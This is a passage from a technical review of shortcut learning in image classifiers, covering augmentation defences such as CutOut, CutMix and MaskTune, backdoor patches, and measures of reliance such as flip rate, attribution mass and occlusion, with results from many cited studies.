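
The fixed square is the closest match to the coloured corner patch. On X-rays, CutOut left the square's gap unchanged at the two highest prevalences. On skin images, CutOut reduced the gap from 0.78 to 0.45 at full prevalence. At 85% prevalence, however, the average gap was larger with CutOut (0.47) than with plain training (0.38), though both figures varied widely between runs.

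CutOut did not help against noise either. This is expected, because the noise covers every pixel and the part of the image that the mask leaves visible still contains it.

CutOut worked better against the moving square, possibly because the square is sometimes near the middle of the image, where random masks land more often. The masks are also rectangles and appear in images of both classes, which may make the presence of a square a weaker clue. Boland and colleagues did not test either explanation.

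Their results for CutMix fit the idea that adding squares to the other class helps. CutMix sometimes pastes the planted square into an image of a healthy patient, and if the pasted region is small, the mixed label stays mostly healthy. Like swapping, CutMix then shows the network the shortcut with the wrong label, which cutout does only by accident. At full prevalence, CutMix reduced the gap on X-rays to 0.50 for the fixed square and 0.13 for the moving one.

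The clean baseline had a gap of 0.41 on skin images with noise, although it had no chance to learn noise as a shortcut. Boland and colleagues suspect that noise destroys useful texture, so a gap can arise without shortcut learning. They stopped training when the loss had not improved for 15 passes on a validation set where the shortcut was equally common in both classes. Stopping this way favours all the methods, because it tends to end training before the model relies more on the shortcut. An engineer who didn't know about the shortcut could not build such a validation set.

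### Moving the shortcut instead of hiding it

Shen and colleagues used the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 to test whether a shortcut becomes harder to learn if it moves. They generated a row of 32 random values and added it to one colour channel of one pixel row, in the upper half of the image for cats and the lower half for dogs. They varied the share of images that received the row and left the others unchanged.

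They then trained a 20-layer ResNet on 28 by 28 crops of these images in three ways. The baseline always used the central crop. Standard random cropping took the crop from a new place in each pass, which shifted the animal and the planted row together. The third version kept the central crop and shifted only the planted row, by up to two pixels in each pass. The animal's pixels were the same as in the baseline, so any improvement had to come from shifting the row.

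When the planted row was in row 9 for cats and row 22 for dogs, the shifts moved it to rows 7 to 11 and rows 20 to 24. These ranges do not overlap, so the row's position still identified the class perfectly, but shifting it improved accuracy on test images without the row. The same happened with starting rows 12 and 19. With starting rows 15 and 16, the shifted ranges overlapped almost completely, so the row's position indicated little about the class. Shifting then left accuracy about the same for almost every share of images with the row.

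The improvement with separate ranges is hard to attribute to a less informative shortcut, because the shortcut's log-odds did not change. The improvement supports the view that augmentation can slow the learning of a shortcut, giving the network more time to learn the animal. Random cropping sometimes raised accuracy further, but this gain may not come from reduced reliance on the shortcut, because moving the animal also helps with ordinary generalisation.

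None of the test images had the planted row. The experiment therefore shows that the networks recognised cats and dogs better, but not how they would classify a cat with the row in the lower half of the image, since a network could have learned both the animal and the row.

### Backdoor patches

In a backdoor attack, an attacker deliberately plants a shortcut. In a simple version, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and labels them all "dog", whatever they show. The trained network classifies ordinary images normally but classifies images containing the patch as "dog". The engineer does not know what the patch looks like or where it is, so a defence that works without this information would be useful.

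Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested ordinary augmentations as defences. They studied CutMix and mixup, which blends two whole images and their labels. In their main backdoor result, CutMix greatly weakened the attack while raising validation accuracy by 9%. They contrasted this with earlier defences, many of which failed against stronger attacks or greatly reduced accuracy. For data poisoning more broadly, they tested attacks adapted to the defence and compared augmentation with differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single example.

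This success may not extend to cutout. If cutout hides the patch on a cat labelled "dog", the image becomes a mislabelled cat, which the network can only memorise. Where the patch stays visible, it still perfectly predicts the attacker's label. CutMix can also paste the patch into images of other classes, which makes the patch a less reliable predictor of that label.

The later medical experiments are consistent with this difference, although their planted squares were not backdoors. On X-rays with a fixed square at full prevalence, CutMix halved the detection gap, while CutOut left it at 1.00. CutMix left the gap at 0.99 when noise was spread over the whole X-ray, which suggests that an attacker might evade such a defence by using a faint pattern across the image instead of a patch.

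### MaskTune

Random masks waste most of their effect on places where there is no shortcut. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, proposed using the network's own attribution maps to decide where to mask. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network on the original images in the usual way.
2. For each training image, make an attribution map for the class that the network considers most likely, even if that class is wrong. The map comes from xGradCAM, which estimates the importance of each area from gradients at one of the network's layers.
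3. Enlarge the map to the size of the image, and set to zero every pixel whose score is more than two standard deviations above the average for that image.
4. Train the network for one more pass, using only the masked images and a low learning rate.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that masking everything above the average, or above a threshold one standard deviation higher, removed a large part of the image, while a threshold of three standard deviations removed very little. They also found that a higher learning rate or more than one extra pass made the network lose useful features from its original training.

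If the map is highest on the coloured corner patch, MaskTune does the same thing as targeted zeroing, but the engineer doesn't need to know where the patch is. The network can no longer use the patch to classify the masked images, so its loss is high until it relies more on the animal.

One experiment added a small blue square to the top left corner of some images of handwritten digits. The task was to separate 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and in the training images the square appeared on 99% of the low digits and 1% of the high ones. One test set had no squares. In the other, every high digit had a square and no low digit did, so a network that used only the square would get every image wrong.

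MaskTune beat plain training by a large margin on both test sets. It also beat RandMask, a control that masks a randomly chosen area instead of the highest-scored one. This suggests that the location of the masks made the difference, and not just the extra training on damaged images. The reversed test set is more demanding than the one without squares because the network can still use the misleading square.

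The digits were, however, an easy case for masking with zeros. Their background is black, so blanking the square leaves an ordinary digit without a shortcut. In a photograph, a black patch in the corner would be a new mark. The square was also well separated from the digit, which made it easier to hide the square without damaging the digit.

The single extra pass also does not show how the network's response to the square changes. In the linear theory, zeroed pixels give no gradient to their own weights, so only weight decay can remove an old response. This experiment used a final learning rate of 0.00125, weight decay of 0.0001 and momentum of 0.9. Momentum multiplies the effect of each step by about ten, but weight decay would still shrink a weight by only about 0.06% in one pass of about 469 steps. A convolutional network shares its filters across the image, so its response could change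 in other ways. But it could also pass the reversed test while still responding to the square, if it gave the digit more weight.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also give a short proof that the fine-tuned network must be at least as complex as the original. The proof assumes that training always finds the least complex network that fits the original data, and that the fine-tuned network fits those data too. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions. It does not show that the additional features are core evidence, since a network can also become more complex by learning another shortcut.

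They also suggest keeping both networks and giving an answer only when the two agree. If a cat had a blue patch, the original network might classify it as a dog and the fine-tuned one as a cat, so the system would give no answer. In practice, the system multiplies the two networks' probabilities and applies a confidence threshold set using validation images. This can make the system safer even if neither network is free of the shortcut, as long as the two rely on different evidence.

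### When the highest-scored region is the object

MaskTune hides the region of each image that contributes most to the trained network's prediction, whether or not it is a shortcut, to make the network use a wider range of features. But if an image labelled "cat" contains a red patch as a shortcut and the cat contributes most, MaskTune hides the cat and leaves the patch. The extra training pass would then make the network rely on the patch even more.

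*Decompose-and-Compose* (Hosseini Noohdani et al., 2024) compared the average xGradCAM scores of the object and the shortcut on two datasets. Waterbirds contains water birds and land birds, mostly on matching backgrounds, so the background is the shortcut. In Dominoes, each image joins a CIFAR-10 picture, which determines the label, to the shortcut, a handwritten digit that usually agrees with the label. After plain training, the bird had a higher score than the background in Waterbirds, but the digit had a higher score than the picture in Dominoes.

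In both datasets, the difference was greatest in the images with the lowest loss. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues conclude that the map favours whichever part makes the label easier to predict across the whole dataset. They argue that this part is the object in many realistic datasets, because the background matches the label less consistently.

They also ran MaskTune on four datasets with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is the person's gender. In MetaShift, the task is to recognise animals and the shortcut is their surroundings.

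| Dataset | Worst group, plain training | Worst group, MaskTune | Average, plain training | Average, MaskTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 86.4% | 91.6% | 93.0% |
| CelebA | 41.7% | 79.4% | 96.0% | 89.5% |
| MetaShift | 61.3% | 66.3% | 73.9% | 73.1% |
| Dominoes | 72.8% | 65.8% | 88.5% | 85.6% |

MaskTune raised worst-group accuracy by 15.6 points on Waterbirds, where the map usually highlighted the bird more than the background, and lowered it by 7.0 points on Dominoes, where the map highlighted the shortcut more. This is the opposite of what we would expect if MaskTune worked by hiding the shortcut. The Dominoes result varied by 4.7 points across three runs, so its exact size is uncertain. The gain on Waterbirds is not good evidence that MaskTune found and hid the background. Masking part of a bird may have taught the network to use the rest of the bird, which is the purpose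 of ordinary cutout.

Class balancing is another possible cause of the large gain on CelebA. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues balanced the two hair-colour classes when they reproduced MaskTune on this dataset. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, and balancing gives the rarer blond class more weight whether or not any pixels are masked.

The researchers' own method, Decompose-and-Compose, uses the attribution map only to divide each image into a high-scoring and a low-scoring part. It combines the presumed core of one image with the remaining part of an image from another class, then retrains the network's last layer on the originals and the combinations. They tried treating each part as the core and kept the choice that gave better worst-group accuracy on validation images. This was the high-scoring part on every dataset except Dominoes.

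This raised worst-group accuracy to 92.3% on Waterbirds and 89.2% on Dominoes. The comparison with MaskTune is not entirely even, because choosing between the assumptions requires validation images with known shortcuts. But the method gives a waterbird a new background instead of an empty one, so the result again suggests that showing the network the shortcut with other labels works better than blanking it.

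In *CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification*, Ebrahimi, Jureček and Stamp (2026) compared masks placed at random with masks placed where attribution scores were low or high. They classified greyscale images made from the bytes of malicious programs into 17 families, and repeated the experiment on the natural images of CIFAR-100. They computed the attribution maps with a ResNet-18 trained without cutout. They then trained new networks on each original image and four or eight copies, each with a black square covering 5% to 30% of its area. For the guided masks, they chose the square's position from the tenth of possible positions with the lowest or highest average score.

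| Dataset | No cutout | Best random | Best low-scored | Best high-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 72.8% | 71.6% | 71.4% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 62.8% | 63.5% | 60.9% |

On CIFAR-100, masking high-scored regions gave lower accuracy than random masking at every mask size. With eight copies and squares covering 30% of the image, accuracy was 59.6% for low-scored masks, 51.7% for random ones and 45.6% for high-scored ones. On malware images, all three kinds of mask reduced accuracy. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that a square of a malware image may encode structure that identifies the family, so hiding it can destroy information.

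The CIFAR-100 results are what we would expect if high-scored masks often hide the object. But the validation images came from the same collection as the training images, so any shortcut they shared would still have been useful. Hiding that shortcut would also lower accuracy, and the experiment had no planted shortcut to help tell these explanations apart.

An engineer who used this comparison to pick the placement with the best ordinary accuracy could pick one that leaves the shortcut intact. If a network relied on the patch in the corner-patch images, the patch would get a high score, so masks placed on low-scored regions would avoid it, as would Gong and colleagues' method.

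### Masks that move the prediction towards a rival class

*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looks for important regions by removing them and running the network again, because gradient maps can misrepresent what the network does. The method, SS-CA, first picks a wrong label from the network's other likely answers, such as "coot" for a picture of a goose. It then divides the image into regions and builds a mask one region at a time, each time adding the region whose removal most shifts the prediction from "goose" to "coot". The search also favours regions that support "goose" when shown on their own.

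The search ends when the answer changes or after a set number of steps. SS-CA then fills the chosen regions with a mixture of a blurred copy, a copy that keeps only coarse detail, and the mean colour. It keeps the edited image only if the fill reduces the goose's lead over the other classes without changing the answer. The network trains on both the original and edited images, with the original labels.

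Chen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet and on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions of the same kinds of object. In one test, they trained only a linear classifier on top of CLIP, a model already trained on pictures and their captions. Accuracy rose from 71.4% to 77.1% on ImageNet and from 31.6% to 49.7% on ImageNet-R. The accuracy of a ResNet-101 changed much less, from 79.0% to 78.9% on ImageNet and from 36.8% to 38.4% on ImageNet-R.

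Most of the gain with CLIP came from the fill. On ImageNet-R, the new way of choosing regions raised accuracy by 3.1 points, and the mixed fill added another 14.9. Blurring removes fine texture, and many drawings and cartoons lack the texture of photographs. The network may have improved because its training images were a little more like the test images, rather than because it stopped relying on a shortcut.

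These tests changed the style of the images but did not reverse a known shortcut. SS-CA could be weak against the corner patch for two reasons. A light blur leaves most of a uniform red square red, so the network could still infer the label from the filled region. SS-CA also discards an edited image if the network's prediction changes. This is likely when the prediction depends entirely on the patch, so the method would leave out the images in which the shortcut matters most.

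### Better scores with the shortcut still in use

Accuracy on images without the shortcut can rise even if the network relies on the shortcut as much as before. This can happen in at least two ways. Cutout can make a network better at recognising objects in general, as it does on datasets with no planted shortcut. The network may also learn more of the core evidence but still use the shortcut when it is visible.

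Boland and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. The next table shows their X-ray results when the square matched the diagnosis in every training image. MIMIC is a collection of X-rays from a different hospital, with no planted squares.

| Training | Square in training | CheXpert, no square | MIMIC, no square | CheXpert, square equally common in both classes |
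|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline | None | 0.754 | 0.737 | 0.755 (fixed), 0.752 (moving) |
| Plain | Fixed | 0.599 | 0.548 | 0.533 |
| CutOut | Fixed | 0.604 | 0.571 | 0.548 |
| Distillation | Fixed | 0.749 | 0.759 | 0.747 |
| Plain | Moving | 0.704 | 0.688 | 0.554 |
| CutOut | Moving | 0.741 | 0.730 | 0.584 |
| Distillation | Moving | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.761 |

With the moving square, the network trained with CutOut learned a good deal about the disease but still relied on the square. It came close to the clean baseline on X-rays without squares, even those from another hospital, and an engineer with only these two test sets would probably conclude that the defence had worked. When squares were present in both classes, the AUC fell to 0.584, and the gap in the detection rate was 0.83.

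The improvement from 0.554 to 0.584 does not show that CutOut weakened this reliance either. Suppose that half the test images in each class have a square, and that the network ranks every image with a square above every image without one. The overall AUC is then a/2 + 1/4, where a is the AUC among images that all have the square or all lack it. An increase in a from 0.61 to 0.67 would produce the whole improvement, even if the network used the square exactly as before.

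Even accuracy on images with a misleading shortcut can rise while the shortcut's influence stays the same. In the earlier example with two clues, the animal's weight was 2.20 and the patch's was 2.94, so the model misclassified every image with a wrongly coloured patch. Suppose better regularisation lets the model read the animal correctly 97% of the time instead of 90%. The animal's weight rises to 3.48 while the patch's stays at 2.94, and accuracy on images with wrongly coloured patches rises from 0% to 97%.

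The patch's weight is still 2.94. Changing the patch from red to blue on a clear picture of a cat lowers the model's confidence in "cat" from 99.8% to 63%. The answer stays correct only because the animal's weight is slightly larger, and the patch could determine the answer again in a picture blurred enough to weaken the animal's signal. MaskTune's success on reversed squares and its higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds could have the same explanation.

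## How to measure what a model relies on

Accuracy can improve while the patch keeps its full influence, so we have to measure that influence separately. We can change the patch and compare the outputs, or use an attribution map to estimate the effect of that change.

### Swapping the patch

The most direct test runs the network on each test image twice, once with a red patch and once with a blue one. The flip rate is the share of the N test images for which the predicted class f changes:

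flip rate = (number of images with f(x_red) ≠ f(x_blue)) / N

A finer measure uses the logit z, which is the log-odds that the network gives to "cat":

logit change = average of z(x_red) − z(x_blue)

In the two-clue model with plain training, the weights are 2.20 for the animal and 2.94 for the patch. A picture of a cat has a logit of 5.14 with a red patch and −0.75 with a blue one, so the logit change is 5.89 and the answer flips. This happens for every image, which makes the flip rate 100%. In the model that recognises animals better, the animal's weight is 3.48, and the same swap lowers the logit from 6.42 to 0.53. The logit change is still 5.89, but the flip rate is zero because the logit stays positive.

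Logits have no fixed scale, however. Doubling every weight in the model doubles the logit change without altering any prediction, so it helps to compare the patch's effect with the animal's. In the plain model, replacing the cat with a dog while keeping the patch changes the logit by 4.39, so the patch has 1.34 times the animal's effect. In the better model, the ratio is 0.85. With real photographs, this comparison is only approximate because changing the animal usually changes the background too.

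We can also test reliance by pasting the patch onto a class that never had it in training. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) trained small convolutional networks on the dogs, ships and automobiles of CIFAR-10. Some of the training dogs had a coloured square in the lower right corner, and their share varied from 0% to 100% in 17 steps. The square was then added to test images of ships. As the share rose, the networks soon began to classify these ships as dogs, but they continued to recognise dogs without the square until nearly all the training dogs had one. Adding the square to ships therefore revealed the networks' reliance on it at a lower share than removing it from dogs did.

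### Testing each clue alone

Another approach shows the network only one kind of evidence at a time. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) does this with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Its core-only images keep the garment and replace all other pixels with the dataset's mean background. For a patch shortcut, its shortcut-only images show the coloured patch on that same background. The patch always matches the label in these images, so a network that uses it can reach 100%. We can summarise the two tests as

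difference = accuracy on core-only images − accuracy on shortcut-only images

A third measure compares accuracy with and without the shortcut on otherwise ordinary images. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, define it as

accuracy gap = accuracy without the shortcut − accuracy with the shortcut as common as in training

A negative gap means the network does better when the shortcut is available. The table shows all these measures for four versions of the two-clue model.

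| Model | Patch's weight | Flip rate | Logit change | Core-only | Shortcut-only | Difference | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 2.94 | 100% | 5.89 | 90% | 100% | −10 points | −5 points |
| Plain, better at animals | 2.94 | 0% | 5.89 | 97% | 100% | −3 points | 0 |
| Patch swapped in half the training images | 0.97 | 0% | 1.94 | 90% | 100% | −10 points | 0 |
| Patch swapped in all training images | 0 | 0% | 0 | 90% | 50% | +40 points | 0 |

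Only the logit change follows the patch's weight in all four rows. The accuracy gap is zero in three rows, although the patch has a large effect in one of those three. Shortcut-only accuracy is 100% whenever the patch has any positive weight, because the image contains no other evidence about the class. Shortcut-only accuracy near chance is therefore good evidence that the network does not respond to the patch, but high accuracy does not show how much the patch matters when an animal is also visible.

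### Turning a map into a number

An attribution map gives each pixel p a score A_p. Three common methods calculate the scores differently:

- An input-gradient map scores each pixel by the absolute gradient of the logit, added up over the three colours.
- Grad-CAM uses a late convolutional layer, where each feature has a coarse grid of activations. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that feature, adds the grids together, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image.
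- Occlusion covers one region at a time, for instance with a grey square, and records how far the class score falls. It needs a separate run of the network for each region but no access to the network's gradients.

Attribution mass is the share of the total score that falls inside the patch:

attribution mass = (sum of A_p inside the patch) / (sum of A_p over the whole image)

The scores must not be negative, or positive and negative values could cancel out. The patch's share of the mass should also be compared with a baseline of 1.6%, which is its share of the image and so what a perfectly even map would give it. If the patch has 10% of the mass, that is 6.4 times the baseline. For a 16 by 16 region, which covers a quarter of the image, the same 10% would be only 0.4 times the baseline.

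Area is a rough baseline, because real maps are uneven without a shortcut too. Photographers tend to put the animal near the middle, which lowers the scores in the corners, while the sharp edges of a coloured square may raise them. A better baseline is a network trained on images in which the patch's colour is random. If that network has 4% of its mass on the patch and the network under test has 10%, the second figure is 2.5 times the baseline.

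A related measure takes the highest-scored pixels, often the top 10%, and counts how many lie in the patch:

top-pixel share = (top-scored pixels inside the patch) / (all top-scored pixels)

The top 10% of a 32 by 32 image is about 102 pixels. Even if all 16 patch pixels are among them, they make up only 15.7% of the total, so a value of 15% is nearly the maximum. A random map would again give about 1.6% on average.

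Grad-CAM is also coarse on small images. If its grid is 4 by 4, each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels, and the coloured patch fills a quarter of one cell. Even if the map spread its entire score evenly over that cell, only 25% of the score would fall on the patch.

### Evidence from planted shortcuts

Researchers can check these measures by planting a shortcut and making it more common in steps. Bacha and George did this with the CIFAR-10 networks described above. Their method, training feature attribution, maps the training images instead of the test image. It first calculates

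S = cos(∇L_test, ∇L_train)

where the two vectors are the gradients of the loss on a test image and on a training image with respect to the network's weights. If S is positive, a small training step on the training image also lowers the loss on the test image. If S is negative, the step raises it. The gradient of S with respect to the training image's pixels then shows which parts of that image are responsible.

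For each proportion of dog images with the square, Bacha and George chose five test ships with the square and mapped the ten most harmful training images for each ship. As the square became more common, more of the top 10% of pixels in the maps fell inside it, and the networks misclassified more ships in the behavioural test, though five test images per proportion is a small sample for the maps.

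They also tested the method without a planted shortcut. They kept only the top-scored 10% of a training image's pixels, filled in the rest with the mean colour and trained for one step. This lowered the loss on the matching test image by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 for a random 10% of pixels. The map therefore identified pixels that affected what the network learned, which is slightly different from identifying the pixels it uses in a new image.

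Tokas and colleagues tested a method that masks a recognisable feature, such as glasses or blond hair, and measures the change in the network's output. Their main evaluation compared the method's scores with reference values that also came from masking. Because this similarity could make the method look better than it was, they added a test with a planted shortcut. They placed a solid block at a fixed position in 0% to 100% of the training images, in steps of 10%, and trained a network at each level. The block's colour depended on the image's class. As the block became more common, the accuracy gap became more negative, and a good method should then give the real features lower scores.

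The correlation between the accuracy gap and the average score of the real features was 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes. For TCAV, an older method based on directions in a network's internal features, the correlations were 0.27 and −0.42. Three versions of another method, which approximates the network with a simpler model, also gave inconsistent correlations.

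These results support masking as a measure of reliance, but with 11 networks per dataset the correlations are imprecise. If we treat the networks as independent, a rough 95% interval for the correlation of 0.85 runs from 0.51 to 0.96. The evidence is also indirect, because the test measured falling scores for real features, not rising scores for the block. A network that had become unsure about every image without a block could show the same fall.

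Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, used maps to compare three networks. The first was the network under test, the second predicted the shortcut itself, and the third learned the original task from balanced data. For each network, they divided the maps into a grid, ranked the cells by average score and took each cell's median rank over the test images. They then asked whether the first two networks ranked the cells alike beyond what the balanced network would explain. The partial correlation measures this:

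r = (r_TS − r_TB·r_SB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²))

T, S and B stand for the test, shortcut and balanced networks, and r_TS is the ordinary correlation between the rankings produced by T and S. For example, if r_TS is 0.8 and the other two correlations are 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.55/0.75, or 0.73. In the corner-patch example, the network that predicts the patch's colour would rank the corner first. A test network that relied on the patch would also rank the corner high, but a balanced network would not.

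On CelebA, again with gender as the shortcut, the partial correlation for a ResNet-50 was 0.96 when only 50 of the 10,000 training images were exceptions to the shortcut. As the share of exceptions rose to 40%, the correlation fell below zero and worst-group accuracy improved. On chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut, the correlation fell from 0.91 towards zero.

Achara and colleagues also tested whether a simple classifier could predict a person's gender from the CelebA networks' last-layer features. Its AUC was 0.982 for the most biased network and 0.972 for the balanced one, although the two networks' worst-group accuracies were very different. A network can therefore contain information about a shortcut without relying on it, so finding the patch's colour in a network's features would not show that the colour affects the network's answer.

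### How maps can mislead

An ordinary saliency map highlights only parts of the input image, so it cannot show that a missing shortcut caused an error. Bacha and George trained a pretrained ResNet-18 to separate sheep from cows, with a red square in the corner of the training images of sheep. The network often classified sheep without the square as cows. When they applied Grad-CAM to one of these errors, the map mainly highlighted the sheep. It could not show the missing square, so a reader might have concluded that the network relied on the right features.

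A map may also reflect the image more than the network. Bacha and George cite earlier sanity checks in which some attribution methods gave similar maps after researchers randomized the network's weights or shuffled the labels. Such a map cannot be good evidence of what the network learned. We can calculate the corner patch's attribution mass with an untrained network. If it is still 10%, the method is probably responding to the outline of the square.

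Someone who wants to hide a shortcut can manipulate the attribution map. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) cites work that questions explanation methods in both ordinary and adversarial settings. With a gradient map, for example, they could choose 100 pixel values on the animal, each between 0 and 1, and add 0.001·sin(10,000x) to the logit for each value x. Together these terms can change the logit by at most 0.1, but each can add up to 10 to a gradient, and the magnitudes of these additions typically total about 640. In a linear version of the plain model, the gradients on the patch add up to 5.89. The patch's attribution mass would therefore fall below 1%, although swapping the patch would have the same effect as before.

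In all the planted-shortcut tests above, the researchers knew the shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case where the user does not know the shortcut. They trained networks that verifiably relied on planted signals, then tested attribution maps, concept-based explanations and rankings of influential training images. None of these methods was effective at revealing an unknown shortcut, especially one that is hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes indicated a shortcut that the network did not use.

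This finding is compatible with the more encouraging experiments. An engineer must choose a region before calculating attribution mass, and one who doesn't suspect the corner has no reason to choose it. A blur over the whole background has no small region to choose. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* is more hopeful and suggests that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. It also notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate such explanations, so part of the disagreement may come from how each study defines success.

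### Occlusion and networks trained on blanks

Occlusion changes the input and so measures behaviour, unlike a gradient map. Tokas and colleagues calculate the effect of a region as

effect = M(x) − M(x̃)

where M is the predicted probability of the class, x is the original image and x̃ is the image with the region masked. In the plain two-clue model, masking the red patch on a cat lowers the probability of "cat" from 99.4% to 90%, an effect of about 9 points. Changing the patch to blue lowers it to 32%. Masking compares the patch with no patch, while swapping compares it with contrary evidence, so a small occlusion effect is consistent with strong reliance.

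Each fill can also distort the result in its own way, so Tokas and colleagues provide seven. Black, for example, can act as a new mark, and blurring tends to preserve the region's average colour. Another fill rotates the hue by 180 degrees, which would turn a red patch cyan, a colour unrelated to the label in the cat-and-dog data.

In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) ran occlusion tests on five datasets with planted or strengthened shortcuts. They used maps to find the regions linked to the task and those linked to the shortcut, and masked 12.5% of the image at a time. For a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, masking task regions lowered accuracy by 26.5 points, masking random regions lowered it by 8.7 points, and masking shortcut regions raised it by 1.3 points.

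We would hope to see that pattern, but other results were less clear. On skin images, masking random regions lowered the ResNet's accuracy by 3.6 points, more than masking the task regions did (2.5 points). Masking shortcut regions sometimes narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups and sometimes widened it. Average accuracy is a weak measure here because the test sets were balanced. Removing a shortcut should lower accuracy on images where the shortcut agrees with the label and raise it on images where the shortcut disagrees, and these changes can cancel out.

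Achara and colleagues call these masking tests "not conclusive". Masked images differ from the training images, so a drop in accuracy may come from the unfamiliar mask rather than the missing evidence. This is a particular problem when comparing a network trained with cutout to one trained without it, because blank regions are unfamiliar only to the second network.

Suppose a black corner also disrupts the plain network's recognition of the animal, lowering the animal's contribution from 2.20 to 1.20. Masking the patch then reduces the logit from 5.14 to 1.20, a fall of 3.94. A network trained with cutout has the same two weights, but the black corner does not affect its recognition of the animal, so its logit falls by only 2.94. By the occlusion test, cutout appears to have reduced reliance on the patch by a quarter, although swapping the patch changes the logit by 5.89 in both networks.

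The error can be much larger if the network has learned to switch between clues. Suppose a network uses the patch when it is visible and the animal when the corner is blank, with a logit of magnitude 5 in either case. Masking the red patch on a cat leaves the logit at 5, so the measured effect is zero, but changing the patch to blue lowers the logit to −5 and flips the answer. Targeted zeroing in half the training images encourages this switching.

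Core-only images with a blank corner have the same weakness, as does a noise fill when the network being tested was trained on noise. Swapping avoids the problem because both versions of the patch look like ordinary training images. An engineer who can only mask should at least use a fill that neither network has seen, and check the effect of applying it to another part of the image.

### Shortcuts that hide one another

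The swap test can also fail if it only counts changed predictions and the images contain more than one shortcut. Suppose the cat-and-dog images have a second coloured patch in another corner, with the same weight of 2.94. A cat with two red patches has a logit of 8.08. Changing either patch to blue lowers the logit to 2.20, which still gives "cat", so the flip rate is zero for each patch. Changing both lowers it to −3.69, and the prediction becomes "dog". Swapping only one patch at a time would therefore not show that the network follows the patches over the animal.

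The logit change does reveal the problem in this case, because each swap lowers the logit by 5.89. It can fail too if the network does not simply add up the clues. For example, a network might add 3 to the logit when it detects red in either corner and nothing extra when it detects both. Masking one patch then has no effect at all, while masking both lowers the logit by 3. We can measure this overlap as

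overlap = effect of changing both − effect of changing the first − effect of changing the second

It is 3 in this example and would be zero if the effects simply added up.

Tokas and colleagues found a similar pattern in PRUE, a model that outlines crop fields from two satellite images, one from the planting season and one from the harvest. Masking areas of complex cultivation in either image alone barely changed the output, but masking them in both changed it a lot. They conclude that PRUE has learned that these areas look different in the two seasons. A simpler explanation is that either image contains enough evidence by itself, and the test does not distinguish between these explanations.

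Testing every combination of shortcuts quickly becomes impractical, since ten shortcuts with two versions each give 1,024 combinations. Reversing all the known shortcuts together and then restoring them one at a time takes fewer tests. Reversing them together shows their combined effect even when each one hides the effects of the others, but it cannot reveal a shortcut the engineer did not think to include.

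## Experiments that measure reliance as well as accuracy

A few studies have trained networks with a defence against a known shortcut and then measured both accuracy and reliance. In the most comprehensive, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel compared two ways of training networks with an outline of the object in each image. One edits the images, and the other penalises the network for attribution outside the outline.

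### Training on the object alone

The images show garments from Fashion-MNIST pasted onto photographs from CIFAR-10 at random sizes, angles and positions. The network has to sort the garments into ten classes. In one version of the dataset, a coloured square in the upper left corner matches the garment's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In a second version, the shortcut is the subject of the background photograph, and in a third it is a tint over the whole image. A fourth version has no shortcut.

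Each version has 20,000 training images and two test sets of 5,000 images each. In the ordinary test set, the shortcut matches the class as often as in training. In the other, it matches 10% of the time, which is chance level for ten classes. Dembinsky and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

Every defence adds one term to the usual loss:

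total loss = classification loss + λ × extra term

The weight λ ranges from 0.05 to 1. The study tests four extra terms:

| Name | Extra term | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Classification loss on a copy that shows only the garment, with the dataset's mean colour everywhere else | Data augmentation |
| Uncertainty | Penalty for preferring any class when a circle covers the garment | Data augmentation |
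| Invariance | Total attribution outside the garment | Attribution penalty |
| Alignment | One minus the cosine similarity between the attribution map and the garment's outline | Attribution penalty |

Sufficiency is close to targeted zeroing of the corner, but it blanks the entire background along with the patch and needs an outline of the object in every image, while corner masking needs only the patch's location. The network also continues to train on the unedited images. When λ is 1, the edited copies count as much as the originals, so the nearest equivalent for the corner patch is zeroing it in half the images.

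Data augmentation raised accuracy on the test set with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 percentage points on average and moved reliance towards the garment. Attribution penalties raised the garment's attribution mass by up to 14 points on average but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

Sufficiency produced the clearest gains in accuracy, with the coloured patch and with backgrounds that agreed strongly with the class. It helped less with the tint because a tint also colours the garment, so blanking the background leaves part of the shortcut in the picture.

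Uncertainty rarely helped, although it penalises the network for naming a class when only the patch and background are visible. The network may have learned to be unsure whenever it detects a circle while still using the patch in ordinary images, but the study did not test this explanation.

### Did reliance really change?

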